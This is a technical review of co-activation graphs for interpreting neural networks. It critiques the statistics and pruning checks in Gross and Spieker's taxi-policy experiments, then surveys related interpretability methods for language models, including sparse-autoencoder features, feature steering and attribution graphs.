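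Following only the policy's own actions keeps the set of states small. *MC PIA*, the instructions for one version of the tool, describes a collision-avoidance model with 1,077,628 states, of which a trained policy could reach only 100,000.

Gross and Spieker build one co-activation graph from all the states with a given label. In one experiment, the label is the property, so every state collected for "finish two jobs" goes into one graph. In another, they label the same states critical or non-critical. A state is critical if its highest and lowest Q-values differ by at least 100, which suggests that a bad choice there would greatly reduce the expected return.

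### The results

| Label | States | Modularity | Layer of top neuron | Top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi finishes one job | 12 | 0.29 | 1 | Fuel, destination (x only), jobs done |
| Taxi finishes two jobs | 206 | 0.25 | 3 | Destination, jobs done |
| Two jobs, critical states | 22 | 0.25 | 4 | Destination, passenger on board |
| Two jobs, non-critical states | 184 | 0.23 | 3 | Destination, current x-coordinate |

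The community overlap is about 97% between one job and two jobs, and about 93% between critical and non-critical states. Gross and Spieker conclude that the same regions of the network process both properties, and that largely the same regions process critical and non-critical states.

Another test used a cleaning robot whose network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. The two properties were running out of energy, with a probability of 0.6, and switching to the wrong room, with a probability of 0.02. The modularity scores were 0.37 and 0.35, the overlap was 0.95, and the features ranked in the same order for both properties. The paper doesn't give the number of states.

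In both environments, the second hidden layer had the most relevant neurons on average. Gross and Spieker suggest that the network has mostly made its decision by then and that the last layer mainly routes it to the right action. PageRank can't establish this, because a layer can have many strong correlations without making a decision. Gross and Spieker (2024) pruned a taxi policy in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* and found no consistent relationship between the layer they cut and the effect on performance.

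The differences between the lists of top neurons are also hard to interpret. In the published figures, the top 50 neurons all have importance values between about 0.8 and 1. With scores this close, changing a few of the states could reorder the list and put a neuron from another layer first.

### Modularity from very few states

In both taxi comparisons, the much smaller set of states has the higher modularity score. Gross and Spieker interpret the higher scores as a sign of stronger interactions among neurons, but small sets produce more chance correlations.

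If the unstated threshold was 0.3, as in the earlier work on image classifiers, about 17% of unrelated neuron pairs would pass it by chance with 12 independent states, and about 9% with 22. With 184 or 206 independent states, almost none would. Neighboring states along a taxi's route are similar rather than independent, so the true rates are probably higher.

These chance edges are enough to produce a positive modularity. Suppose that all neurons are unrelated and have normally distributed activations. We pick one of the 12 states and sort the neurons into two groups, those above their own average in that state and those below it. Two neurons with a measured correlation of r fall into the same group with probability

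1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The average of this probability over all edges above 0.3, weighted by edge strength, is 0.66. The expected share is 0.5, so the division has a modularity of 0.16, even though it comes from applying an arbitrary rule to noise. If the graph keeps every positive edge, the modularity is 0.12. Louvain would probably find a division with higher modularity.

A large part of the 0.29 for one job could therefore be noise. The same rule gives 0.13 for 22 states, so the small gap between 0.25 for critical states and 0.23 for non-critical states is not evidence of stronger interactions either.

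### Features that hardly vary

The ranking for one job is also odd because its top three features include the x-coordinate of the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs. Until the first drop-off, the destination is constant and the number of completed jobs is 0. Constant features should have no edges and a very low PageRank.

The 12 states may include some from just after the drop-off, when the job count changes to 1 and a new passenger appears. The job count and the destination would then change together, along with much of the network's activity, which could give both features many strong edges. Or the program may have replaced undefined correlations with some other value. In either case, a high rank would not mean that the policy uses these features to drive the first passenger.

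Fuel's high rank is easier to explain. Fuel presumably falls steadily as the taxi drives, so over a single trip it correlates with any neuron whose activation steadily rises or falls along the route. That would give fuel a high rank even if it had no effect on the policy's actions.

### The pruning check

Gross and Spieker tested the rankings by cutting all outgoing connections from the top features and running the model checker again. Without the destination and the job count, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. Without the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the job count, the probability of finishing one job fell from 1 to 0. They take this to confirm that the method identifies relevant neurons.

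They explain the 0.25 by saying that the policy now picks one of the four destinations at random. But the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so it can't pick at random. Cutting a feature's connections has the same effect as setting the feature to 0, so the policy would treat every passenger as if they wanted to go to the point (0, 0). If one of the four destinations is at that point, the taxi would go to the right place for one passenger in four.

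Together, the two results weaken the ranking for one job. A taxi can't finish two jobs without finishing the first, so the policy without the destination and the job count must still finish the first job at least 25% of the time. If the first trip involves no chance, it must finish that job every time. The policy that never finishes the first job lacks the fuel level, the job count and half of the destination. Of these, the other policy has only the fuel level, so losing the fuel level is the most likely cause of the failure. The check gives no reason to think that the other two features matter for the first job.

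Even the fuel result is ambiguous. Setting the fuel level to 0 makes the tank look empty at every step. The simulation ends when the fuel runs out, so the policy never acted with an empty tank during training. It might fail because the input is unusual rather than because it depends on the exact fuel level. Replacing the fuel level with its average would be a useful second test.

The check also lacks a control, because Gross and Spieker don't report the effect of removing low-ranked features. The taxi's own position is not among the top features for two jobs, though a policy probably needs it to reach four different places. If removing the position lowered the probability to 0.25 or less, the check would not separate important features from unimportant ones.

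In the 2024 study, Gross and Spieker removed the x-coordinate of the passenger's location from a taxi policy, and the probability of finishing two jobs stayed at 1. This agrees with the 2025 ranking, where the passenger's location isn't among the top features. However, the two studies may have used different trained policies, and removing one feature is a milder test than removing three. Removing a single feature doesn't always cause a large drop. Across the five environments in the 2024 study, it changed nothing in three, lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.98 in one, and lowered it from 0.68 to 0.25 in another.

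A complete control would test every set of three features. The taxi has ten features, which can form 120 such sets. According to *MC PIA*, building a taxi model with 252 states takes about three seconds, so a researcher could test all the sets in about six minutes. The share of sets that do at least as much damage as the top three features would show how unusual the reported result is.

### Do the same regions process both properties?

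If the unnamed formula behind the overlap figures is matched-label agreement, the figures are well above what chance would produce. The limit from the modularity scores puts chance agreement between one job and two jobs at √(0.71 × 0.75), or 73%. The table also rescales each overlap so that this limit counts as 0 and identical groupings count as 1:

| Comparison | Reported overlap | Limit for chance agreement | Rescaled overlap |
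|---|---|---|---|
| One job and two jobs | 97% | 73% | 0.89 |
| Critical and non-critical states | 93% | 76% | 0.71 |
| Two cleaning-robot properties | 95% | 64% | 0.86 |

This rules out one dominant group as the explanation for the 97%. Such a group would have to contain about 98.5% of the neurons in both graphs, which would limit the modularity to at most about 0.03.

Sampling noise can't easily explain the high overlap either. If the groups in the 12-state graph were mostly accidental, they would look very different from the groups in the 206-state graph. Noise affects strong correlations less. With 12 independent states, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.9 has a standard error of only about 0.06, so groups of strongly correlated neurons could still be detected in such a small sample. The overlap suggests that the taxi network has such groups.

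That argument depends on details that the paper doesn't give. If "overlap" means the unadjusted Rand index, two unrelated divisions into 40 equal groups would reach 95%. Neurons that never fire could also inflate the score. If 90% of the neurons are silent in both sets of states and the program counts each one as a match, the other 10% would need to agree only 70% of the time to give a total of 97%. Any negative edge weights could also invalidate the limit for chance agreement.

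The 12 states are also almost certainly among the 206, because the taxi has to finish the first job before it can finish the second. They make up only 6% of the larger set, so the overlap probably contributes little to the 97%. But the experiment compares the first job with both jobs together, and comparing it with the second job alone would be more informative.

The duplication could be far greater for the cleaning robot. Both searches start from the same state and follow the same policy. Because the robot switches to the wrong room only 2% of the time, the search for that event has to cover nearly everything else the robot might do. The two searches may collect almost the same states, so a 95% overlap and identical feature rankings would be unsurprising.

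Critical and non-critical states don't have this problem, because no state is in both sets. But labeling states by the network's own outputs can create differences between the graphs. Suppose a network has two outputs, with Q-values of (0, 0), (0, 100), (100, 0) and (100, 100) in four states. The correlation between the outputs is 0 over all four states, −1 over the two critical ones and 1 over the other two. Sorting the states by the gap between the outputs produces this contrast. The effect should be weaker with the taxi's six outputs, and it would tend to lower the overlap, so it doesn't explain the 93%. It might help explain why the top neuron for critical states is in layer 4, close to the outputs.

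If the overlap does count matched neurons, and silent neurons don't dominate it, the evidence suggests that neurons whose activations vary together on the first trip mostly still do so when the second trip is included. It does not show that the policy relies on the same neurons for both trips, since a network can use different groups while the groupings stay the same. Still, it would be surprising if the network used separate neurons for the second passenger, because both trips require the taxi to find a passenger, drive and avoid running out of fuel.

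### Later work on the same tool

Gross and Spieker planned to apply co-activation graphs to several agents at once and to safe pruning. Gross's later work on hospital treatment and bridge maintenance uses other methods to explain policies.

The hospital policy chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, based on 47 features. Gross removed features one at a time and recalculated the probability of survival after each removal, the kind of comparison the taxi experiment lacked. The fluid dose over the previous four hours had by far the largest effect. As a second check, he shuffled each feature's values across states, which keeps the values realistic, and the same feature ranked first in 93.4% of states. These results are much stronger evidence that a feature matters than a high PageRank, because both tests measure changes in what the policy does.

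*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trains a policy to maintain three bridges and mentions the co-activation paper only in a list of additional capabilities. It measures how strongly the policy's output responds to a small change in each feature. In the 2,636 states where bridge 2 was in poor condition and the others in good condition, the policy still responded more to the condition of bridge 1 (1.43 on average) than to that of bridge 2 (1.11). When bridge 3 was the worst, its condition ranked only sixth among the features.

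Like the taxi experiment, this method compares conditions, but it uses thousands of states and measures effects on the output. It can show which features a policy responds to in each condition, but not whether the policy uses the same hidden neurons across conditions, which co-activation graphs were meant to show.

### Experiments that would settle the question

Anyone repeating the taxi experiment first needs to know the type of correlation, the threshold, how to treat negative correlations and silent neurons, and the overlap formula. Gross and Spieker link to the "co_activation" branch of the COOL-MC code, which is the obvious place to look for these settings. With the community sizes, a reader could also calculate the chance level directly instead of relying on a limit.

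The researcher should next collect more states for the first job. In the sepsis model, Gross added an artificial initial state that leads at random to the conditions in which patients arrive. The same method could start the taxi at different positions, with different passengers and fuel levels. The researcher could then build a separate graph from each job's states, using the same number of states for each and no state in both. The researcher should compare the overlap between the jobs with the overlap between two random halves of the same job, keeping all states from one route in the same half.

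Repeating this with several trained policies would show whether the result is specific to one training run. If untrained networks given the same states also reached 97%, the figure would be weak evidence of what the taxi policy had learned.

The decisive experiment removes each community of hidden neurons and runs the model checker again. The checker gives exact probabilities for the model, whereas ablations of image classifiers only measure accuracy on a sample of pictures. Random starts matter here too, because with a fixed first trip and no chance events, the probability of finishing the first job can only be 0 or 1, which hides partial damage.

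The second job needs its own score because a taxi that fails the first job never reaches the second. Dividing the probability of finishing both jobs by the probability of finishing the first gives the chance of success on the second job once the first is done. For example, if removing a community lowers the probability of finishing the first job from 1 to 0.6 and the probability of finishing both from 1 to 0.3, the chance of success on the second job is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

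If removing the same communities harms performance on both jobs more than removing layer-matched random sets of neurons, that directly supports the claim of shared processing. If one community matters mainly for the first job and another mainly for the second, the policy uses different neurons for the two jobs despite the 97% overlap.

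## Using co-activation graphs on transformers and language models

The taxi policy and the image classifiers have at most a few thousand neurons and give one answer per input. A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and it processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all language models are transformers. Their ordinary neurons are in MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers that carry information from one token to another. Anyone building a co-activation graph of such a model has to decide again what counts as an input and as a node.

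### One activation per token

Every neuron in a transformer outputs one number for each token, so a text of 200 tokens gives 200 activations per neuron. We can treat each token as a separate input or reduce each text to a single number per neuron, and the choice can change the sign of an edge's weight. Suppose we have two texts of four tokens each. In the first text, neuron U has an activation of 1 on the first token and neuron V has an activation of 1 on the second. All their other activations are 0. Over the eight tokens, their correlation is −0.14. If we take each neuron's highest activation in each text, the correlation is 1. Token-level edges connect neurons that respond to the same words, while text-level edges can also connect neurons that respond to different words in the same kinds of text.

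The original method is easiest to apply to transformers that classify whole texts, because these still have one output neuron per class. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) built graphs for a small transformer of their own and for BERT, a pre-trained language model. The nodes were the hidden units of the encoder layers, which turn a text into lists of numbers without generating new text. Classes with related meanings clustered together in the graphs, and the network confused similar classes more often than dissimilar ones. This repeats the finding from image classifiers and has the same weakness, except that the similarity is in the words rather than the pixels.

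### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mention in *Circuit Tracing* that this is likely because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Polysemantic neurons make the structure of a co-activation graph less clear. Suppose one neuron fires on one subject that makes up 1% of all tokens, and another fires on that subject and an unrelated one of the same size. If both neurons output either 0 or 1, their correlation is 0.70. If the second neuron fires on ten such subjects in total, the correlation is 0.30, and with an eleventh the edge falls below the usual threshold. Louvain also puts the second neuron in only one community, although it belongs equally to all of its subjects.

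The nodes of a co-activation graph can be features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many of these features correspond to a single recognizable concept, so a group of them is easier to interpret than a group of neurons.

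However, the features depend on the autoencoder as well as the language model. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that features occur together in clusters, but that these clusters become smaller and rarer as the autoencoder gets wider. A community in a feature graph may therefore exist only because a narrow autoencoder split a concept among several coarse features. One way to check is to look for the community again with an autoencoder of a different width.

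### Cutting down the number of pairs

A layer of 16,384 features has 16,384 × 16,383/2 possible pairs, or about 134 million. The table compares this with other graphs, assuming four bytes of memory per correlation:

| Nodes | Pairs | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4,012 neurons (MobileNetV2 graph) | 8 million | 32 MB |
| One layer of 16,384 features | 134 million | 0.5 GB |
| One layer of 65,536 features | 2.1 billion | 8.6 GB |
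| 20 layers of 16,384 features | 54 billion | 215 GB |
| 430,080 neurons (30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B) | 92 billion | 370 GB |

A program can save memory by calculating the correlations in blocks and keeping only the strong ones. Chance correlations are a harder problem, because sparse features are inactive on most tokens. If each of the 16,384 features fired on exactly one token of a 1,000-token sample, about 134,000 pairs of unrelated features would have a correlation of 1 by chance.

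Most researchers therefore select features before computing correlations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph for each prompt. In each layer, it keeps only features that are among the five most active on at least one token, so a 32-token prompt has at most 160 features per layer. It also allows edges only between adjacent layers. For a 32-token prompt, this leaves at most 25,600 feature pairs between two adjacent layers, instead of 268 million.

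Finally, Deng and colleagues dropped features active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large collection of text. Such features respond in so many contexts that they would connect almost all the others in the graph. But in preliminary experiments, ablating them made the model's output incoherent. A graph without them is easier to read but unsuitable for ranking neurons or features by importance, because it leaves out some that the model needs most.

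### Maps of which features occur together

One can also link two features by counting how often they appear in the same piece of text, instead of correlating their activations. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) does this for a biology textbook. It starts with about 65,000 features from one layer of a Gemma model and removes those that respond to punctuation, formatting or general textbook language, partly by comparing the biology book with textbooks on world history and geology.

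A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. The weight of the edge between two features is their Jaccard coefficient, counted over sentences. The team also built graphs that count over paragraphs, subchapters and chapters instead. Two features that never share a sentence but appear in exactly the same chapters have an edge weight of 0 in the sentence graph and 1 in the chapter graph.

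In the sentence graph, features from the same chapter lie close together, and some concepts link neighboring topics. Winnicki and colleagues arranged the graph without chapter labels, but their filter favored features concentrated in particular chapters, which makes this result more likely. A graph of the book's own words would probably show similar regions. The graph is a useful index to the features but weak evidence about how the model processes biology.

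### Do specialized neurons form modules?

Community detection can also test whether neurons with a known specialty work as a group. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, studied neurons that matter for rare tokens in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Removing any of the top 15 to 20 neurons changed the model's loss on rare tokens far more than the trend among the other neurons would suggest. (The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.)

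Liu correlated the activations of these neurons over 1,000 contexts and kept correlations above 0.1 or below −0.1. He ran Louvain 100 times and took the division with the highest signed modularity. Signed modularity is the score for the positive edges minus the score for the negative edges. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.11 for these neurons, while random groups of neurons scored 0.04 in Pythia-410M and 0.09 in GPT-2 XL. None of the differences was significant. Liu concludes that the specialized neurons are spread through the layer and do not form modules.

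The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the graphs contain only the neurons in the group. Low modularity means the group doesn't split into clear subgroups, but the whole group could still be one module. For example, if 16 neurons all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, keeping them together gives a modularity of 0, and splitting them in half gives −0.03. A better test would be to build a graph of the whole layer and check whether the specialized neurons share a community more often than random neurons do. The paper also defines rare tokens in two ways. The main text splits all tokens at the median frequency, but the appendix compares tokens that occur fewer than 100 times with tokens that occur more than 10,000 times.

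Keeping only the best of 100 Louvain runs also hides how much the runs differ. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) instead groups nodes by how often they share a community over 100 runs.

Ablations provide better evidence of specialization than modularity does, because neurons can have a specialized effect whether or not their activations form a community. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to tasks in a given domain, then replaced each neuron's activation with its value on an alternative input. Doing this to the neurons selected on language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on those tasks but by only 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. Setting the activations to zero or to their averages also did more damage within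 a domain than across domains.

Functional networks modeled on brain research give a similar result. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off ten such networks in GPT-2, which together contain less than 2% of its neurons, harmed its performance on news classification, while switching off a random 15% of neurons had little effect.

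Other researchers look for hubs, the units with the highest degree. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) connects hidden units whose activations correlate over the tokens of a text, and reports that disabling the hubs sharply reduces accuracy. This supports ranking neurons by degree, but hubs may be active in nearly every context and serve a general function needed for all predictions. Disabling equally active neurons with few edges, for comparison, would show whether a hub's place in the graph matters.

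### Steering a model with groups of features

Deng and colleagues tested their groups by using them to change the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. To find a group for China, they gave the model a prompt that named the capitals of three other countries and ended with "The capital city of China is". They connected two features in adjacent layers if their correlation over the tokens of this prompt was above 0.9. After dropping the frequent features, they took the connected components, which are sets of features linked to each other directly or through other features. This method requires no resolution setting, but a single accidental edge can join two groups.

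The edges are weak evidence for the groups. "China" occurs only once in the prompt, so any two features that fire only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. The main evidence for the groups is what happens when someone switches them off or on.

Before any intervention, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China component switched off, the most likely answers were other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. When the component for capital cities was switched off instead, the most likely next word was "the", followed by "China".

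To steer the model, the team switched off the component for the concept or relation in the question and amplified a different one. They used new prompts without worked examples. In a question about China's language, for instance, they replaced the China component with the one for Nigeria, and the model answered "English". The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the change was meant to produce:

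| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of a word | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformation of a verb | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The 23% for verb relations is an average of very different results. Steering toward the first letter of a verb worked 81% of the time and toward its capitalized form 31%, but steering toward a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, may handle such relations better than groups of features do.

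These steering results are stronger evidence of shared processing than community overlap is. The main China component was identical for questions about capitals and currencies, but this could be because both prompts contain the word "China". Amplifying the Nigeria component produced "Abuja" for one question and "English" for another, which wouldn't happen if it only made the model more likely to mention Nigeria. The same features supply what the model needs to answer different questions about a country.

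Some of the success comes from the team picking or combining components by hand, looking for predictable effects on the output, and tuning the strength of the amplification. The tasks were also small, with ten countries, eleven words and eight verbs. A graph isn't always necessary. On the country questions, steering with the single most influential feature worked in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. Using the full components added 10 to 15 percentage points.

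The components also varied in how specific they were to their task. Switching off components from the country task left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translations. Switching off verb components reduced accuracy to 73% on country questions and to 63% on verb questions about other combinations.

### When removing a community improves the model

A community can be statistically significant and still contribute nothing useful to the output. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, demonstrates this with attention heads, which choose the tokens from which to carry information. For 2,000 texts, he recorded whether each head was more narrowly focused on one token than usual. He estimated how strongly each pair of heads was linked after accounting for all the others, clustered the heads, and removed one cluster from each model. He compared each removal with five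 random sets of heads of the same size. These are the results for natural text:

| Model | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 points |
| Pythia 1B | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 points |
| OLMoE, selected texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 points |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 points |

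OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. When Xu clustered its attention heads over all the texts, the clusters barely matched known types of head. He then sorted the texts into four groups by the subnetworks they used. In one group, the match was three standard deviations above the average for random divisions of the texts. Yet removing a cluster found in that group lowered the loss, and lowered it more on the other texts than on that group's texts.

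The heads in this cluster vary together, but at the positions tested, their combined effect mostly made the predictions worse. Removing random sets of heads also lowered the loss, which suggests that the positions were unusual, so the cluster might be useful elsewhere. With only five random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Still, the experiment shows why a significant grouping can't replace an ablation.

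The choice of measure also matters. In Pythia 1B, the loss hardly changed, but accuracy fell and the score of the correct token dropped from 12.2 to 9.2, so someone who measured only the loss might have dismissed the cluster.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use graphs whose directed edges estimate how much one feature affects another on a single prompt. The weight of an edge is the activation of the earlier feature times the strength of its connection to the later one. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5. If the earlier feature is inactive on a prompt, the edge disappears from that prompt's graph.

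An attribution graph of the toy network from the start has no edge between neurons B and C, although their correlation is 1. It does connect A to D, whose correlation is 0, through a helper neuron. When A is 4, the helper that computes A's excess over 2 receives 4 from A, adds a constant of −2, and outputs 2 to D.

These graphs take much more preparation than co-activation graphs. Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, and trained them on 100 million tokens. A co-activation graph of neurons needs only recorded activations, and a graph of sparse features can use an autoencoder that someone else has already trained.

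Transcoders also imitate the MLP layers imperfectly. In an 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the largest transcoder gave the same next token in 50% of tested cases. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back in so that the output matches the original model's exactly, but the steps leading to it may still differ. They therefore test the graph by changing features in the original model, and the effects generally agree with it.

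| | Co-activation graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Edge weight | Correlation over many inputs | Estimated direct effect on one prompt |
| Direction | None | From earlier to later features |
| Preparation | Recorded activations | A trained transcoder |
| Main gap | Cause and effect | Why attention selects certain tokens |
| To compare two conditions | One graph for each | Many graphs for each |

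Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. A finding also applies only to the prompt studied until someone reproduces it on others.

### Communities of neurons with joint effects

Researchers can combine the two approaches by estimating effects on many separate prompts and looking for neurons that repeatedly matter together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to that activation, and used the absolute value as the neuron's score. For each prompt, they kept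 the top five neurons in each of 30 layers, then counted how often each pair appeared together.

Neurons that often reach the top five will sometimes appear together by chance, so the edge weight is a z-score that corrects for this. If two unrelated neurons each appear on 1% of the prompts, they should share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. Reaching the minimum z-score of 8 requires about 1,250 shared prompts. The team divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm, using a measure that compares the density inside each group with a fixed value, which avoids modularity's resolution limit.

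One community contains six neurons that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of removing them by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same. On random prompts ending in "an", the median was 4.99, while removing six random neurons gave values near 0. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the community. When they instead removed nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, keeping only these six and four that are active in most contexts, the median was 0.053.

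On new prompts, communities of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The other predictions may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

A community for multiplication comes closest to demonstrating shared processing. Removing its 42 neurons, which span four layers, changes the predictions on explicit multiplications such as "2\*8=", on prime factorizations and on conversions from kilometers to miles. Keeping them while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in the tested layers largely preserves the predictions. The tests don't cover the attention heads or the other layers, which might handle the three tasks differently.
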